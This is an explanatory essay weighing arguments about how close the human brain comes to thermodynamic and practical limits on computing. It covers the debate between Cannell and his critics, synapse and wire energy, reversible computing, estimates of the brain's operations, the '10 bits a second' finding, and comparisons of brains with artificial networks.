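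Jared Kaplan, then a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the brain's computing was so obviously far below the thermodynamic limit that the limit hardly seemed relevant, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020). He said using the limit was like using the world's population as an upper bound on the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election.

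Kaplan also argued for counting synaptic events rather than molecules. A brain near the limit would need to do a vast amount of computing inside each neuron, beyond what passes between synapses. But neurons are similar across species, including simple animals that have very few of them, and it is hard to see why those animals would have evolved so much internal computing. This argument rests on plausibility, but it makes the lower rows of the table harder to defend.

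### Does a reliable bit need more energy?

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that the Landauer limit is the wrong minimum for any useful machine. He says that at that energy a bit is reliable only if the machine has unlimited time, and that otherwise heat scrambles it about half the time.

Think of a bit as a ball in one of two valleys with a ridge between them. If the ridge has height E, the chance that heat carries the ball over it is roughly

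e^(−E/kT)

An electronvolt (eV) is the energy an electron gains by crossing one volt, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The Landauer limit at body temperature is about 0.02 eV. With a ridge of 0.1 eV, the ball ends up in the wrong valley a few per cent of the time, so a machine performing 10¹⁴ operations a second would make trillions of errors a second. With a ridge of 1 eV, it would make about one error every three minutes. Cannell therefore takes 1 eV, about 54 times the Landauer limit, as the energy of a reliable bit.

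The LessWrong user DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that a machine needs this energy to hold a bit but doesn't have to lose it. A crude machine erases the bit by lifting the ball over the ridge and letting it drop, which turns the full 1 eV into heat. A careful machine could lower the ridge until the ball wanders freely between the valleys, slowly raise the floor of one valley, and then put the ridge back. When the floor has risen by E, the chance that the ball is still in that valley is

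1 / (1 + e^(E/kT))

The machine does work only when the ball is there to be lifted. Adding up the average work over the whole rise gives

∫ dE / (1 + e^(E/kT)) = kT ln 2

once the floor is much higher than kT. By the time it has risen 1 eV, the ball is almost certainly in the other valley, and the machine has still used only the Landauer minimum on average. A bit can therefore be very reliable without costing 54 times the limit to erase.

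This works only if the floor rises slowly and whatever moves the floor and the ridge loses very little energy of its own. Cannell doubts that any real mechanism could do that. He also replied that conventional computers lose all of a bit's energy every time they erase it, and that the passage DaemonicSigil relied on, from the engineer Michael Frank, is about hypothetical machines of another kind.

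DaemonicSigil is right about what physics allows, but Cannell is right about neurons, which charge and discharge their membranes with every spike and recover none of the energy. Even so, accepting 1 eV as the minimum energy for a reliable bit in conventional computing narrows the gap only by a factor of 54. Ten watts shared among 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second is about 620,000 eV per event. If a synaptic event did the work of one reliable bit, it would still use about 620,000 times that minimum, which happens to be close to Yudkowsky's figure.

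### How much work does a synapse do?

Cannell tries to close the rest of the gap by arguing that a synaptic event does far more than handle one bit. In an artificial neural network, each connection multiplies an incoming signal by a stored number, the connection's strength. Cannell thinks a synapse does much the same with up to 8 bits of precision, but in analogue form, with the result represented by the amount of electric charge that flows.

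A precise analogue signal needs many charges because the number that flows fluctuates at random. If about N charges flow, the number typically varies by around √N, so a receiver can distinguish only about √N levels. An 8-bit number has 256 levels, which requires 256², or about 65,000, charges. Cannell rounds this to 100,000. At 0.1 eV per charge, one multiplication needs at least 6,500 eV, about 350,000 times the Landauer limit. For the whole brain, he estimates a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt, depending on how many synaptic events there are.

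He gives several reasons for choosing 8 bits. Artificial networks seem to need 5 to 8 bits per connection to learn well. Above about 8 bits, digital circuits use less energy than analogue ones. He also says the predicted 100,000 charges match estimates of how many ions cross the receiving cell's membrane during a typical transmission.

DaemonicSigil objected that nothing in physics requires the multiplication to be analogue. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers erases at most 16 bits, and erasing 16 bits takes at least 0.32 eV, about 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. Cannell called this nonsense because it leaves out the energy needed for reliable bits and for the wiring inside a digital multiplier. He estimated that a digital circuit that did everything a synapse does would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more. Each transistor would use at least 1 eV per operation,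 plus about ten times that for its wires.

Yudkowsky raised a more intuitive objection in the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023). A synapse releases around 10,000 transmitter molecules for one spike and later has to take them back up. Thousands of ions also enter the receiving cell, which has to pump them out again. All of these steps are irreversible. He could not see how such a system could be within three orders of magnitude of the best possible efficiency, and called the claim "physical nonsense that fails a basic sanity check".

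Cannell replied that a synapse also stores the connection's strength and adjusts it as the brain learns, often in response to signals that travel back from the receiving cell. Storing this strength takes more precision than passing on a signal, because the synapse has to accumulate many small, noisy changes. Yudkowsky answered that none of this explains why each job needs thousands of molecules. When pressed, Cannell said he was "not certain" that synapses work almost as efficiently as physically possible, and that he meant they make reasonable trade-offs.

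The match with the measured number of ions is weaker evidence of efficiency than it looks, because a wasteful synapse that needed only 1,000 ions could also move 100,000. The prediction also depends heavily on the assumed precision. Cannell cites measurements that put the average synapse in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, at about 5 bits. By his rule, 5 bits need only 32², or about 1,000, charges, which is 64 times fewer than predicted. He answers that the most precise synapses account for most of the total energy, because energy rises steeply with precision, but the minimum then depends on how common those synapses are.

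Unreliable transmission is a bigger problem for the argument. If a synapse fails to transmit four spikes out of five, as Quanta Magazine's figure implies, it can't be multiplying each spike by a number with 8-bit precision. Its strength may be that precise when averaged over many spikes, but then one multiplication takes many synaptic events.

Another commenter thought Cannell had confused the computing needed to imitate a synapse with the computing that the synapse does. Simulating a container of gas might take 10¹⁵ operations a second, but that doesn't mean the gas is performing that many. The commenter accepted that synapses, unlike gas particles, do useful work that looks like multiplication, but argued that this doesn't make the brain as a whole efficient. Someone would still have to show how much of the synapse's complicated behaviour the brain uses.

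### Do signals lose energy at every nanometre?

Sending signals between cells also takes energy, and Cannell thinks the minimum is at least as high as the one for synapses. He models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long because that is roughly the quantum wavelength of a 1 eV electron. Each tile copies a bit from the tile before it, and each copy loses the energy of one bit, 0.1 to 1 eV. A bit that travels a millimetre passes through a million tiles, so sending it that far takes roughly 10 to 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules).

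Cannell then applies this to the brain, assuming that its axons and dendrites total about a million kilometres in length. At an average of 10 bits a second, they would use about 1 watt for reliable signals, or 0.1 watts for less reliable ones. Adding the minimum for synapses brings the total to between 0.2 and 2 watts, so he concludes that a 10-watt brain is probably within an order of magnitude or so of the limit for its size.

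DaemonicSigil answered that moving a bit requires no minimum energy, because moving it doesn't erase it. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and a machine could recover the launch energy by slowing the drive down at its destination.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist, made a more specific objection in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). Engineers can predict how a metal wire will behave from its resistance, capacitance and inductance per unit of length, without needing to know the wavelength of its electrons. In his example, a wire is a tenth of a millimetre long and its voltage rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. The signal crosses the wire so much faster than the voltage rises that the whole wire is always at practically the same voltage. No part of the wire has to replace an old bit with its neighbour's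 new one, so Landauer's argument about erasure doesn't apply along it.

The wires in real chips lose about as much energy as Cannell's model predicts, which Byrnes attributes to their voltage. A transistor needs around 500 millivolts to switch reliably, and chips use the same voltage in their wires. Each time the voltage changes, the chip charges or discharges the wire, which takes energy proportional to the wire's capacitance and the square of the voltage. With Byrnes's assumptions, this comes to about 11 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, at the low end of Cannell's range.

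But a signal in a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out clearly from thermal noise. Chips therefore use about 700 times the voltage and about 500,000 times the energy they need. Engineers could in principle avoid this with tiny converters that raise the voltage at each transistor, or with mechanical switches that respond to lower voltages. Researchers have demonstrated some of these ideas in the lab, but Byrnes doesn't expect to see them in commercial chips soon.

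Axons also fall within Cannell's range. A typical cortical axon 0.3 micrometres thick has about 9 picofarads of membrane capacitance per millimetre. Raising the voltage of one millimetre by 100 millivolts takes nearly 6 million sodium ions, and pumping them out takes about 2 million ATP molecules, or some 160 femtojoules. If a spike conveys 3 to 6 bits, the axon uses 27 to 54 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

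Ordinary circuit theory explains this agreement between axons and chips without a hard limit. Both charge a capacitor along the whole length of the wire and then throw the charge away. An axon has about a hundred times the capacitance of a chip's wire of the same length but uses a fifth of the voltage, so the two have similar losses. Cannell instead regards the agreement as evidence of a hard limit, since evolution and engineers reached it separately and with different materials.

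### A cable that beats the limit

One way to test a proposed minimum is to look for something that goes below it. Ege Erdil, who took part in the same discussion, suggested doing this with a communications cable, and a commenter called spxtr worked out an example. A certain rigid coaxial cable 100 metres long delivers 94 milliwatts at the far end for every watt put in, at a frequency of 5 gigahertz. The other 906 milliwatts become heat. The most information the cable can carry is

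B log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the range of frequencies available (5 gigahertz), S is the power received and N is the power of the thermal noise, about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ watts. This gives 160 billion bits a second. The loss is then a little over 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, nearly 200 times below the bottom of Cannell's range.

A real cable wouldn't do quite so well, because the formula assumes perfect encoding and a perfect receiver. Cannell estimated that actual coaxial equipment uses 1 to 5 femtojoules, which is still below his range. He added that he had only ever meant his figure to cover the thinnest, most densely packed wires. Coaxial cables are thousands of times too thick to connect the parts of a chip or a brain. His figure may sensibly describe an engineering trade-off between space and energy, but it no longer follows from Landauer's principle.

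If the minimum for wires does not apply, Cannell's estimate for synapses implies that the brain uses 10 to 100 times the necessary energy. With an average precision of 5 bits instead of 8, the gap would be up to 64 times larger.

The calculations by Erdil, spxtr and Byrnes came out of a contest. In April 2023, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had been impressed by Cannell's essay and had given a talk on it, offered $250 to anyone who seriously checked its technical claims. At the time, he thought DaemonicSigil's reply relied on exotic machines that Cannell had explicitly excluded. The contest drew more than a hundred detailed comments, and Gietelink Oldenziel announced the results that July in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023). Erdil, DaemonicSigil and Byrnes were among the winners and received $150 each. Cannell contributed some of the money.

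Gietelink Oldenziel had become "much more skeptical" of Cannell's position and thought the tile model was probably invalid, though he still found much of Cannell's writing on trade-offs in brain and computer design sensible. His change of mind is weak evidence against the model, because he described himself as a layman and awarded the prizes for new and substantial arguments, not for being right. The cable calculation and Byrnes's account of the voltage are much better reasons to reject it.

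### Conventional and reversible computing

Cannell's main defence is that he was discussing only conventional computing. He conceded to critics that he should say "limits for conventional computation" when he means that. DaemonicSigil had complained that describing the brain as near the thermodynamic limit uses the authority of thermodynamics to support claims about engineering. If practical difficulties prevent anyone from building anything better than a brain, the brain would be the best available computer but still far from the thermodynamic limit.

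In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell argues that Yudkowsky's figure of half a million must also refer to conventional computing, because Yudkowsky blames the inefficiency on pumping ions, which would be irrelevant in a comparison with an exotic superconducting machine. This reading is possible, but Yudkowsky wrote of "the thermodynamic limit", and a limit set by thermodynamics alone does not exclude exotic machines.

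The main alternative to conventional computing is reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits. An AND gate, a basic component of chips, takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. When it outputs 0, the input could have been any of the other three pairs, so the gate has lost information. A reversible gate keeps enough of its input to run backwards. According to *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures*, in 1973 Bennett began studying how programs could save energy by making more of their steps reversible. The basic method is to keep every intermediate result until the answer is ready, copy the answer, and then run the computation backwards, which undoes the intermediate results instead of erasing them.

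Riedel told Open Philanthropy that this need not be very slow. A method that Bennett published in 1989 takes perhaps two or three times as long as the ordinary computation and needs only modestly more memory. The machine still has to erase some bits when it takes in new data and writes its answers, but in most interesting computations these are far fewer than the bits in the intermediate results.

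Cannell thinks the practical obstacles to reversible computing are severe. A conventional computer removes small errors at every step, because it discards each slightly distorted signal and produces a fresh one. In a reversible computer the errors build up, and correcting them requires erasing bits, which reversible computing is meant to avoid. He also expects reversible machines to be larger and slower, and says engineers disagree about whether they are practical.

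Riedel points out that reversible logic isn't worth using while a computer loses thousands of kT per operation, and the brain loses much more than that. If a synaptic event erases 16 bits, the heat that Landauer's principle requires is less than a millionth of the energy the event uses, so using reversible logic to avoid those erasures would save almost no energy.

Neurons also don't seem to compute reversibly, and Kaplan gave two physical reasons. First, when transmitter molecules diffuse across a synapse, they mix with the surrounding fluid, which raises entropy and can't be undone without using energy. Second, neurons make their signals large enough to overwhelm the noise, which also produces waste heat. A reversible neuron would need a very specialised component, protected from its warm and noisy surroundings, and he saw no sign of one.

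### A step that may be near the limit

Levy, Berger and Fleidervish found that a neuron uses at least 17 million times the Landauer limit for each bit, but they think one event inside it comes close to the limit. This event takes place where the axon leaves the cell body and the spike begins. A typical neuron has about 750 sodium channels there, and a spike starts when enough of them open. Each channel opens when charged parts of the protein shift across the membrane.

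Levy and colleagues assume that the last of these shifts before the spike carries 2.6 electron charges across 50 millivolts, which takes 2.1 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, about seven times the Landauer limit. They estimate that the timing of the spike conveys 6 bits. If the last shift determines that timing, the shift uses only slightly more energy per bit than the Landauer limit.

For this to work, the last five or so synaptic events, which arrive within about an eighth of a millisecond, would have to reach the channels with their timing almost intact. Levy and colleagues conjecture that something in the neuron corrects the distortion of signals on the way. Their calculation also generously assigns all 6 bits to a single shift, although thousands of earlier events brought the neuron to the point where one more shift could fire it. When they include all the charge that has shifted in the 750 channels by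 then, the energy rises to 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per bit, or about 900 times the limit.

Levy and colleagues calculate that the sodium channels' step uses only 0.002 per cent of the energy from synaptic activity, but they propose that natural selection perfected it when its efficiency mattered more. On their account, the first neurons, some 600 million years ago, had few synapses and no long, branching dendrites, so getting signals to the channels would have used much less energy. The dendrites, which use more energy, evolved after the channels had been refined. This fits the evidence that real sodium channels respond nearly as fast as thermal noise allows, but nobody has measured how efficiently early neurons computed.

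### How much of the gap could another design close?

The 34-million-fold gap doesn't mean that natural selection could have produced a neuron 34 million times more efficient. Part of the gap, a factor of 54, comes from giving each bit enough energy to be reliable and then dissipating that energy. Only a machine that recovers its signal energy could avoid this loss, and Cannell is right that nobody knows whether such machines can be practical. Riedel notes that people have built special-purpose devices that erase bits at close to the Landauer limit, but that no useful, general computer comes close to it. He considers building one an extraordinarily hard engineering problem and thinks it reasonable to guess that brains haven't solved it either.

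The remaining factor of 620,000 has more ordinary causes. Neurons use thousands of ions or more to represent each signal, and they charge long stretches of membrane to transmit it. Thermodynamics doesn't require either. A conventional design could save energy by having less capacitance or using fewer charges for each signal. But in a living cell, fewer ions mean fewer open channels and more noise, and less membrane means less room for synapses. Pigeon neurons use about a third as much energy as mammalian ones, which is a small saving compared with the total gap, a factor of 34 million.

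Cannell's estimate of the gap is much smaller but has the opposite weakness. It assumes that a synaptic event has to be a high-precision analogue multiplication and that signals have to lose energy along every nanometre of wire, which describes something very like a brain. Even if his calculation were sound, it would show only that a machine of this kind could save little energy. Another kind of machine might do the same job with far less.

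## Whether efficient neurons make an efficient thinker

How much energy a brain needs for a task depends on two quantities:

energy per task = energy per operation × operations per task

More efficient neurons reduce the energy used per operation but not the number of operations, which depends on the brain's method for the task. Even if neurons used as little energy as living cells can, the brain could waste most of it on a method that takes far more operations than necessary. A brain with inefficient neurons could still use little energy overall if its methods needed few enough operations.

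Suppose a machine has to find one name in an alphabetical list of a million. If it reads from the top, it checks about 500,000 names on average. If it instead checks the middle name, discards the half of the list that can't contain the right one, and repeats, it needs about 20 checks. Even if each of those 20 checks used a thousand times as much energy, the second search would use about 25 times less energy overall.

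Nobody can yet compare the brain's methods with the best possible ones in this way, because most of the brain's methods are unknown. Carlsmith (2020) reports in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that neuroscientists rarely know what task a circuit performs outside the regions that handle the senses and movement. He describes a test by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of an old microprocessor. They could observe and alter every part of the chip, but the methods did not reveal how it organised its processing.

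### What counts as an operation

A person might take ten seconds to multiply 47 by 86 mentally, and in that time the brain handles about 10¹⁵ synaptic events. A small multiplying circuit gets the answer with perhaps 10,000 transistor switching events. If a synaptic event and a transistor switching event were the same unit of work, the brain would be doing a hundred billion times as much work as the circuit to get the same answer.

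But most of those synaptic events had nothing to do with the sum, since the brain was also seeing, listening and keeping the body upright. The multiplying circuit can't recognise a friend in a crowd. The conversion rate between the two units therefore depends on the task. Cannell accepts this in a footnote to *Brain Efficiency*, where he calls the case for inefficiency "quite strong" for tasks such as multiplying large numbers. He claims that brains are efficient at the tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision.

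Carlsmith avoids the exchange rate by asking a different question. How many operations a second would be enough for a computer to do any task that a human brain can do, if it had the right software? He counts floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is one piece of arithmetic on two numbers. His main estimate multiplies three quantities:

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
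| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOPs per synaptic event | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOPs per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

The low estimate treats a synaptic event as a single addition of the synapse's strength to the receiving cell's voltage. The high estimate allows for complications, such as the way the current rises and fades, which another researcher estimated at 40 FLOPs per event.

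A model of the brain also has to compute when each neuron fires. The simplest standard models take 5,000 to 13,000 FLOPs a second per neuron, while one that simulates the ion channels takes about 1.2 million. For 100 billion neurons, the totals are roughly 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOPs a second, respectively. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's estimates for simulating a brain, which Carlsmith cites, rise with the level of detail, from 10¹⁵ operations a second for a coarse network model to 10⁴³ for one that tracks single molecules.

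Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second is enough, and sees a less than 10 per cent chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. He compares the problem to building a bridge when you know of only one other bridge across the river. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, that many are enough, but a better engineer might need far fewer. If the old bridge is steel, asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to it makes little sense until you say what the bricks have to do.

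We therefore can't use Carlsmith's figures to judge whether the brain is efficient. They estimate how much computation would probably suffice, and the minimum could be far lower. Paul Christiano, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the best possible and use most of its resources. If he is right, a count of the brain's operations would be close to the minimum for those tasks, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

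### Slow parallel parts and fast serial ones

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argues that a good enough designer could build a mind as capable as a human one with fewer operations than the brain uses. One of his reasons is that the brain is slow and does many things at once, and a fast machine can imitate a slow parallel one more easily than the reverse.

A machine that performs 1,000 operations a second, one after another, can do 1,000 separate sums in a second. So can a machine with 1,000 processors that each perform one operation a second. But if each sum starts from the result of the one before, the serial machine still takes a second, while the parallel machine takes nearly 17 minutes because only one of its processors can work at a time. Yudkowsky's example is a word processor on a computer that runs at only 100 cycles a second. The computer might need a billion processors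 to keep up with its user, but that wouldn't mean word processing inherently requires so much computation.

Yudkowsky sees a similar asymmetry in precision. A precise machine can imitate a noisy one by adding random numbers to its results, but noisy parts need extra work, such as averaging, to imitate a precise machine. Averaging takes 100 independent noisy parts to reduce the error tenfold. He accepts that neurons could be wired to add whole numbers exactly, and more efficiently than a person adding 16,986 and 11,398 in their head. But he expects the circuit would still need more synapses than a chip needs transistors.

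A neuron takes around 10 milliseconds to collect a few spikes and pass on a result, and people can recognise an object or understand a word in a second or less. The brain must therefore do these tasks in no more than about 100 sequential steps, however many neurons work in parallel at each step. This limit is known as the hundred-step rule, and it applies only to quick tasks. Someone who thinks about a problem for an hour has time for 360,000 steps, though a chip that runs at a billion cycles a second gets through as many in less than a thousandth of a second.

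Yudkowsky thinks a clear thinker should simply accept that fast serial steps reduce the computation general intelligence needs. It follows from his argument that a serial machine needs no more operations than a parallel one, apart from bookkeeping. But it needs fewer only if the task contains long chains of dependent steps that the parallel machine has to work around. Arithmetic contains such chains, and perhaps much of planning and proof does too. Whether most of intelligence does is an empirical question that the asymmetry between serial and parallel machines can't settle alone.

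### Fetching the data

Cannell replies that counting operations leaves out most of the time and energy that computing takes. Operations need data, and fetching data from a large memory takes both. Light crosses 10 centimetres in a third of a nanosecond, so a serial computer that fetches data from a random place in a memory of that size at each step can take only a few billion steps a second, however fast its processor is. He estimates that a fully parallel device of the same size could in principle perform 10¹⁶ times as many.

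Cannell thinks parallel machines also have an advantage in energy use. To run one step of a brain-sized network, a graphics chip has to read about 10¹⁵ bits of connection strengths from memory some 3 centimetres away, which he estimates takes about 3 kilojoules. The brain stores each connection's strength in the synapse that uses it, so only the neurons' signals have to travel far, and they amount to about 10,000 times less data.

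This is a good reason to build a brain-sized network like a brain. But it assumes that the task needs a brain-sized network, which is part of what Yudkowsky disputes. A circuit can multiply two numbers without reading 10¹⁵ bits. Cannell's argument is strong for tasks that draw on a huge store of knowledge at every step, and Yudkowsky's is strong for long calculations that need little memory. Human thought includes both kinds of task, but nobody has measured the proportions.

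### From vision to reasoning

Cannell's best example is vision, since people recognise complex scenes in only a dozen to 100 steps. He concludes that the depth of the brain's circuits (the number of steps from input to answer) is close to the minimum. He argues that this extends to the rest of thought because the cortex is a general-purpose learning system. The "visual" parts are ordinary cortex that receives signals from the eyes, and they will learn to process sound if they receive it instead.

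But a small number of steps is weak evidence of efficiency. Neurons are so slow that an animal whose vision took 10,000 steps would need 100 seconds to notice a predator. Selection would therefore favour shallow circuits even if they needed a hundred times as many neurons as deeper ones. Cannell acknowledges that the width of circuits, meaning the number of neurons working side by side, is a more complicated case.

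Artificial networks suggest that some visual tasks need surprisingly few units. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) point out that AlexNet, an early image classifier, sorted photographs into 1,000 categories with 650,000 artificial neurons, the equivalent of a few square millimetres of cortex. The comparison is unfair because the brain also judges distance, follows movement and guides the hands. Still, it shows how hard it is to infer that a circuit is economical just because it works well and quickly.

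Extending the result to reasoning is harder still. Vision suits a parallel machine because the brain can analyse every patch of the image at the same time, but deliberate thought proceeds mostly one step at a time. People who face two tasks at once have to delay one of them, and even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, although a player who could examine thousands at once would have a huge advantage. If the cortex is general-purpose, as Cannell says, reasoning uses the same kind of tissue as vision for a job that suits it much less well. The similarity of the tissue is evidence that the parts used for reasoning are as good as those used for vision, but not that the brain's methods of reasoning are as good as its methods of seeing.

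### What one neuron computes

If each neuron does a lot of useful computing, the brain may achieve more with its energy than we would infer from a count of synaptic events. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested how complicated a neuron is by training an artificial network to imitate a detailed computer model of a large cortical neuron receiving random synaptic inputs. According to Carlsmith, who describes the 2020 version of their work, a network seven layers deep with 128 channels in each layer predicted the model neuron's spikes to the millisecond with high accuracy, and accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in its voltage.

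People often take this to mean that one neuron is equivalent to a whole deep network. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that models of human neurons are harder for networks of the same size to imitate than models of rat neurons. It attributes the difference to human neurons' larger, more intricate dendrites and to their synaptic receptors, whose response rises more steeply with voltage.

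The results show that a neuron does more than add up its inputs. But the objection about simulating a container of gas applies here too, because a neuron can be hard to imitate without doing much useful work. Carlsmith estimates that running this network, or either of two similar ones trained to imitate cells in the retina, takes 10⁷ to 10¹⁰ FLOPs a second per neuron. For 100 billion neurons, that comes to 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOPs a second, well above his main range.

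Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues used a simpler model to predict the voltage of a different model cell with over 90 per cent accuracy. It added up the cell's inputs and applied a single curve to the total. Their inputs resembled those in a living brain, whereas Beniaguev's team used random ones, so a neuron's extra complexity may matter less in ordinary use. To find out whether that complexity makes the brain more efficient, researchers would have to remove it and see whether the animal gets worse at anything.

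### Ten bits a second

Another approach is to ignore the parts and measure what the whole person achieves. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits of information a second. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character conveys only about one bit, so the typist's rate is 10 bits a second. Meister told The Transmitter that this amounts to choosing among about 1,000 strings of letters every second. Zheng and Meister collected similar figures for other tasks:

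| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest level | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The rates differ by a factor of ten, and the one for speech is too high because it counts some redundant information. But all of them are far lower than the rate at which the senses take in information. Zheng and Meister calculate that the light receptors in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second, so behaviour uses roughly one bit in 100 million. The ratio depends on where one measures. *Vision* (2025) starts from the signals that leave the eye, at about a megabyte a second, and estimates that people recognise about 40 bits of that, or one bit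 in 200,000.

At 20 watts and 10 bits a second, the brain uses 2 joules per bit, about 7 × 10²⁰ times the Landauer limit. This ratio doesn't show that the brain is wasteful, because the number of bits in a decision doesn't measure how much thought it needs. Choosing among 32 legal moves in a chess position produces at most 5 bits. A grandmaster may take twenty minutes over that choice and find a far better move than a beginner who produces 5 bits in a second by moving at random.

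Zheng and Meister's more interesting puzzle is why the brain needs so many neurons for such a low output. They reject the explanation that neurons are unreliable, because a single cortical neuron can transmit about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person. They also find few spare copies, since a small stroke in the visual cortex can cause blindness in part of the visual field.

Using many neurons to process sensory information makes sense, but decisions seem to need few. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons reproduces many findings about how monkeys make simple visual choices. A fruit fly navigates, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000. The human prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, has as many neurons as 5,000 flies, yet people can follow only one train of thought at a time.

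This could be because efficient neurons are arranged wastefully. But Zheng and Meister suggest it could instead be because ordinary life requires constant switching between small tasks. Making tea, for example, involves about 45 of them. The brain may need billions of neurons to set up each task and send the right information to it, and laboratory experiments with two or three simple choices would hardly reveal that work.

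Critics have mostly objected to what the figure of 10 bits a second leaves out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025). He and Andrew Pruszynski then published a reply arguing that the brain works at more than 10 bits a second. In an invented example, a walker who adjusted 50 muscles ten times a second, choosing among four levels of force for each adjustment, would process up to 1,000 bits a second.

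Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, interprets the 10 bits per second as the rate of high-level choices. Someone solving a Rubik's cube chooses a turn only a few times a second, but each turn requires the brain to position the fingers, coordinate muscles and correct the grip by touch. Zheng and Meister count none of this, because it doesn't change which turn the person makes. Jiang also points out that their measurements can't rule out a faster stream of plans that the person never acts on.

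The critics are right that 10 bits a second isn't the speed of the whole brain. Most of the brain's work may not be counted in that figure, so low output alone doesn't show that the brain is wasteful. But much of the puzzle about deliberate thought remains, since walking and gripping don't explain why people can't consider two chess moves at once.

### How many examples a learner needs

A brain could also be efficient by learning a lot from little experience. In 2022 Cannell compared people with the artificial networks of the time. On ImageNet, a set of photographs with some very obscure categories, unpractised people included the right label in their top five guesses for about 75 per cent of the images, and practised people for about 95 per cent. The best networks reached about 99 per cent after training on a million labelled images. Another network, which had first learned from unlabelled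 images, matched the practised people with about 100 labelled examples per category.

People seem to need far fewer labels, but they have also had more practice at seeing. At one image a second, a person has seen about a billion images by the age of 32. If the brain handles 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second, it has handled about 10²³ by then. Carlsmith cites about 10¹⁹ FLOPs for training ResNet-152, another image classifier. Even if only a tenth of the brain's events served vision, that would be a thousand times as many operations as the network used. Synaptic events and FLOPs are different units, and the person learned much more than labels, but a learner that needs few labelled examples may still need a great deal of computation.

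People clearly learned language from fewer words than machines did. Cannell estimated that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had trained on about 100 billion words, ten times as many as an older person has encountered. He expected such models to need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to perform as well. Language models have improved greatly since then, so that range is a poor guide to how much data a machine needs. Cannell thought the comparison unfair, because people learn what words refer to by seeing and handling things.

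Cannell's claim that a machine had matched human learning in the board game Go appears to rest on an arithmetic error. He says that AlphaZero reached champion level after about 4 million positions, or 40,000 games, which is about what a professional plays in ten years. But he describes its training as 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each, or 400 million in total. At 100 positions a game, that is equivalent to 4 million games. Carlsmith gives a similar figure of about 5 million for AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program. By this count, the professional needed about a hundredth as many games.

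Even that comparison favours people, because AlphaGo Zero taught itself from scratch, while a professional learns from teachers and centuries of recorded play. Machines can also make up for less experience with more computation. EfficientZero, which Cannell also discusses, learned to play Atari games at a human level from two hours of play, but it evaluated a huge number of simulated situations as it learned.

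Natural selection has shaped the brain people are born with, so they don't start from nothing in any subject. Zheng and Meister calculate that the genome could supply at most 0.8 gigabytes of information about how to build a brain. That is a generous upper limit, but even a small fraction of it could save a child a lot of learning.

How much people learn after birth is just as uncertain. At 10 bits a second, a person who never slept would take in less than 4 gigabytes in 100 years. Zheng and Meister estimate that the synapses could store about 50,000 gigabytes, so the brain would have over 10,000 times the capacity it needs. Cannell estimates that a lifetime's compressed sensory input would roughly fill the synapses, which implies an intake about 30,000 times larger than at 10 bits a second. So the brain's memory looks either far too large or about the right size, depending on how much people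 learn from what they don't consciously notice.

### Similar features in brains and machines

Artificial neural networks trained on natural images usually develop early-layer units that respond to edges at particular angles, much like neurons in the primary visual cortex. Cannell regards such similarities as strong evidence that the brain's circuits are efficient, because evolution and engineers reached the same solution independently.

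The similarity is good evidence that detecting edges is a useful way to start analysing an image. A mathematical theory called sparse coding explains why: a few edges can describe most natural images compactly. But the two searches were not entirely separate, because engineers borrowed the idea of layered networks from the brain. The resemblance is also clearest when they restrict each unit to a small patch of the image, as the cortex does.

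Matching features also don't show that brains and networks are equally efficient, because the two can detect the same edges with very different numbers of operations. Cannell's argument that brains and networks follow the same kind of law, in which errors fall steadily as computing increases, has the same weakness. Two learners' error curves can have the same shape even if one learner needs a thousand times as much computing to reach the same error rate.

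### What differences among people suggest

People's brains have much the same components and use similar amounts of power, yet people differ greatly in what they can do. Carlsmith cites estimates that the number of neurons varies by 10 to 50 per cent within a species, and that normal human brains vary about twofold in size. If one person solves a mathematical problem in an hour and another needs ten, their brains use about 72 and 720 kilojoules at 20 watts. Differences in the number of neurons seem unlikely to explain a tenfold gap when they are that small. The slower person's method, knowledge or wiring must be well short of what human neurons allow, at least for that problem.

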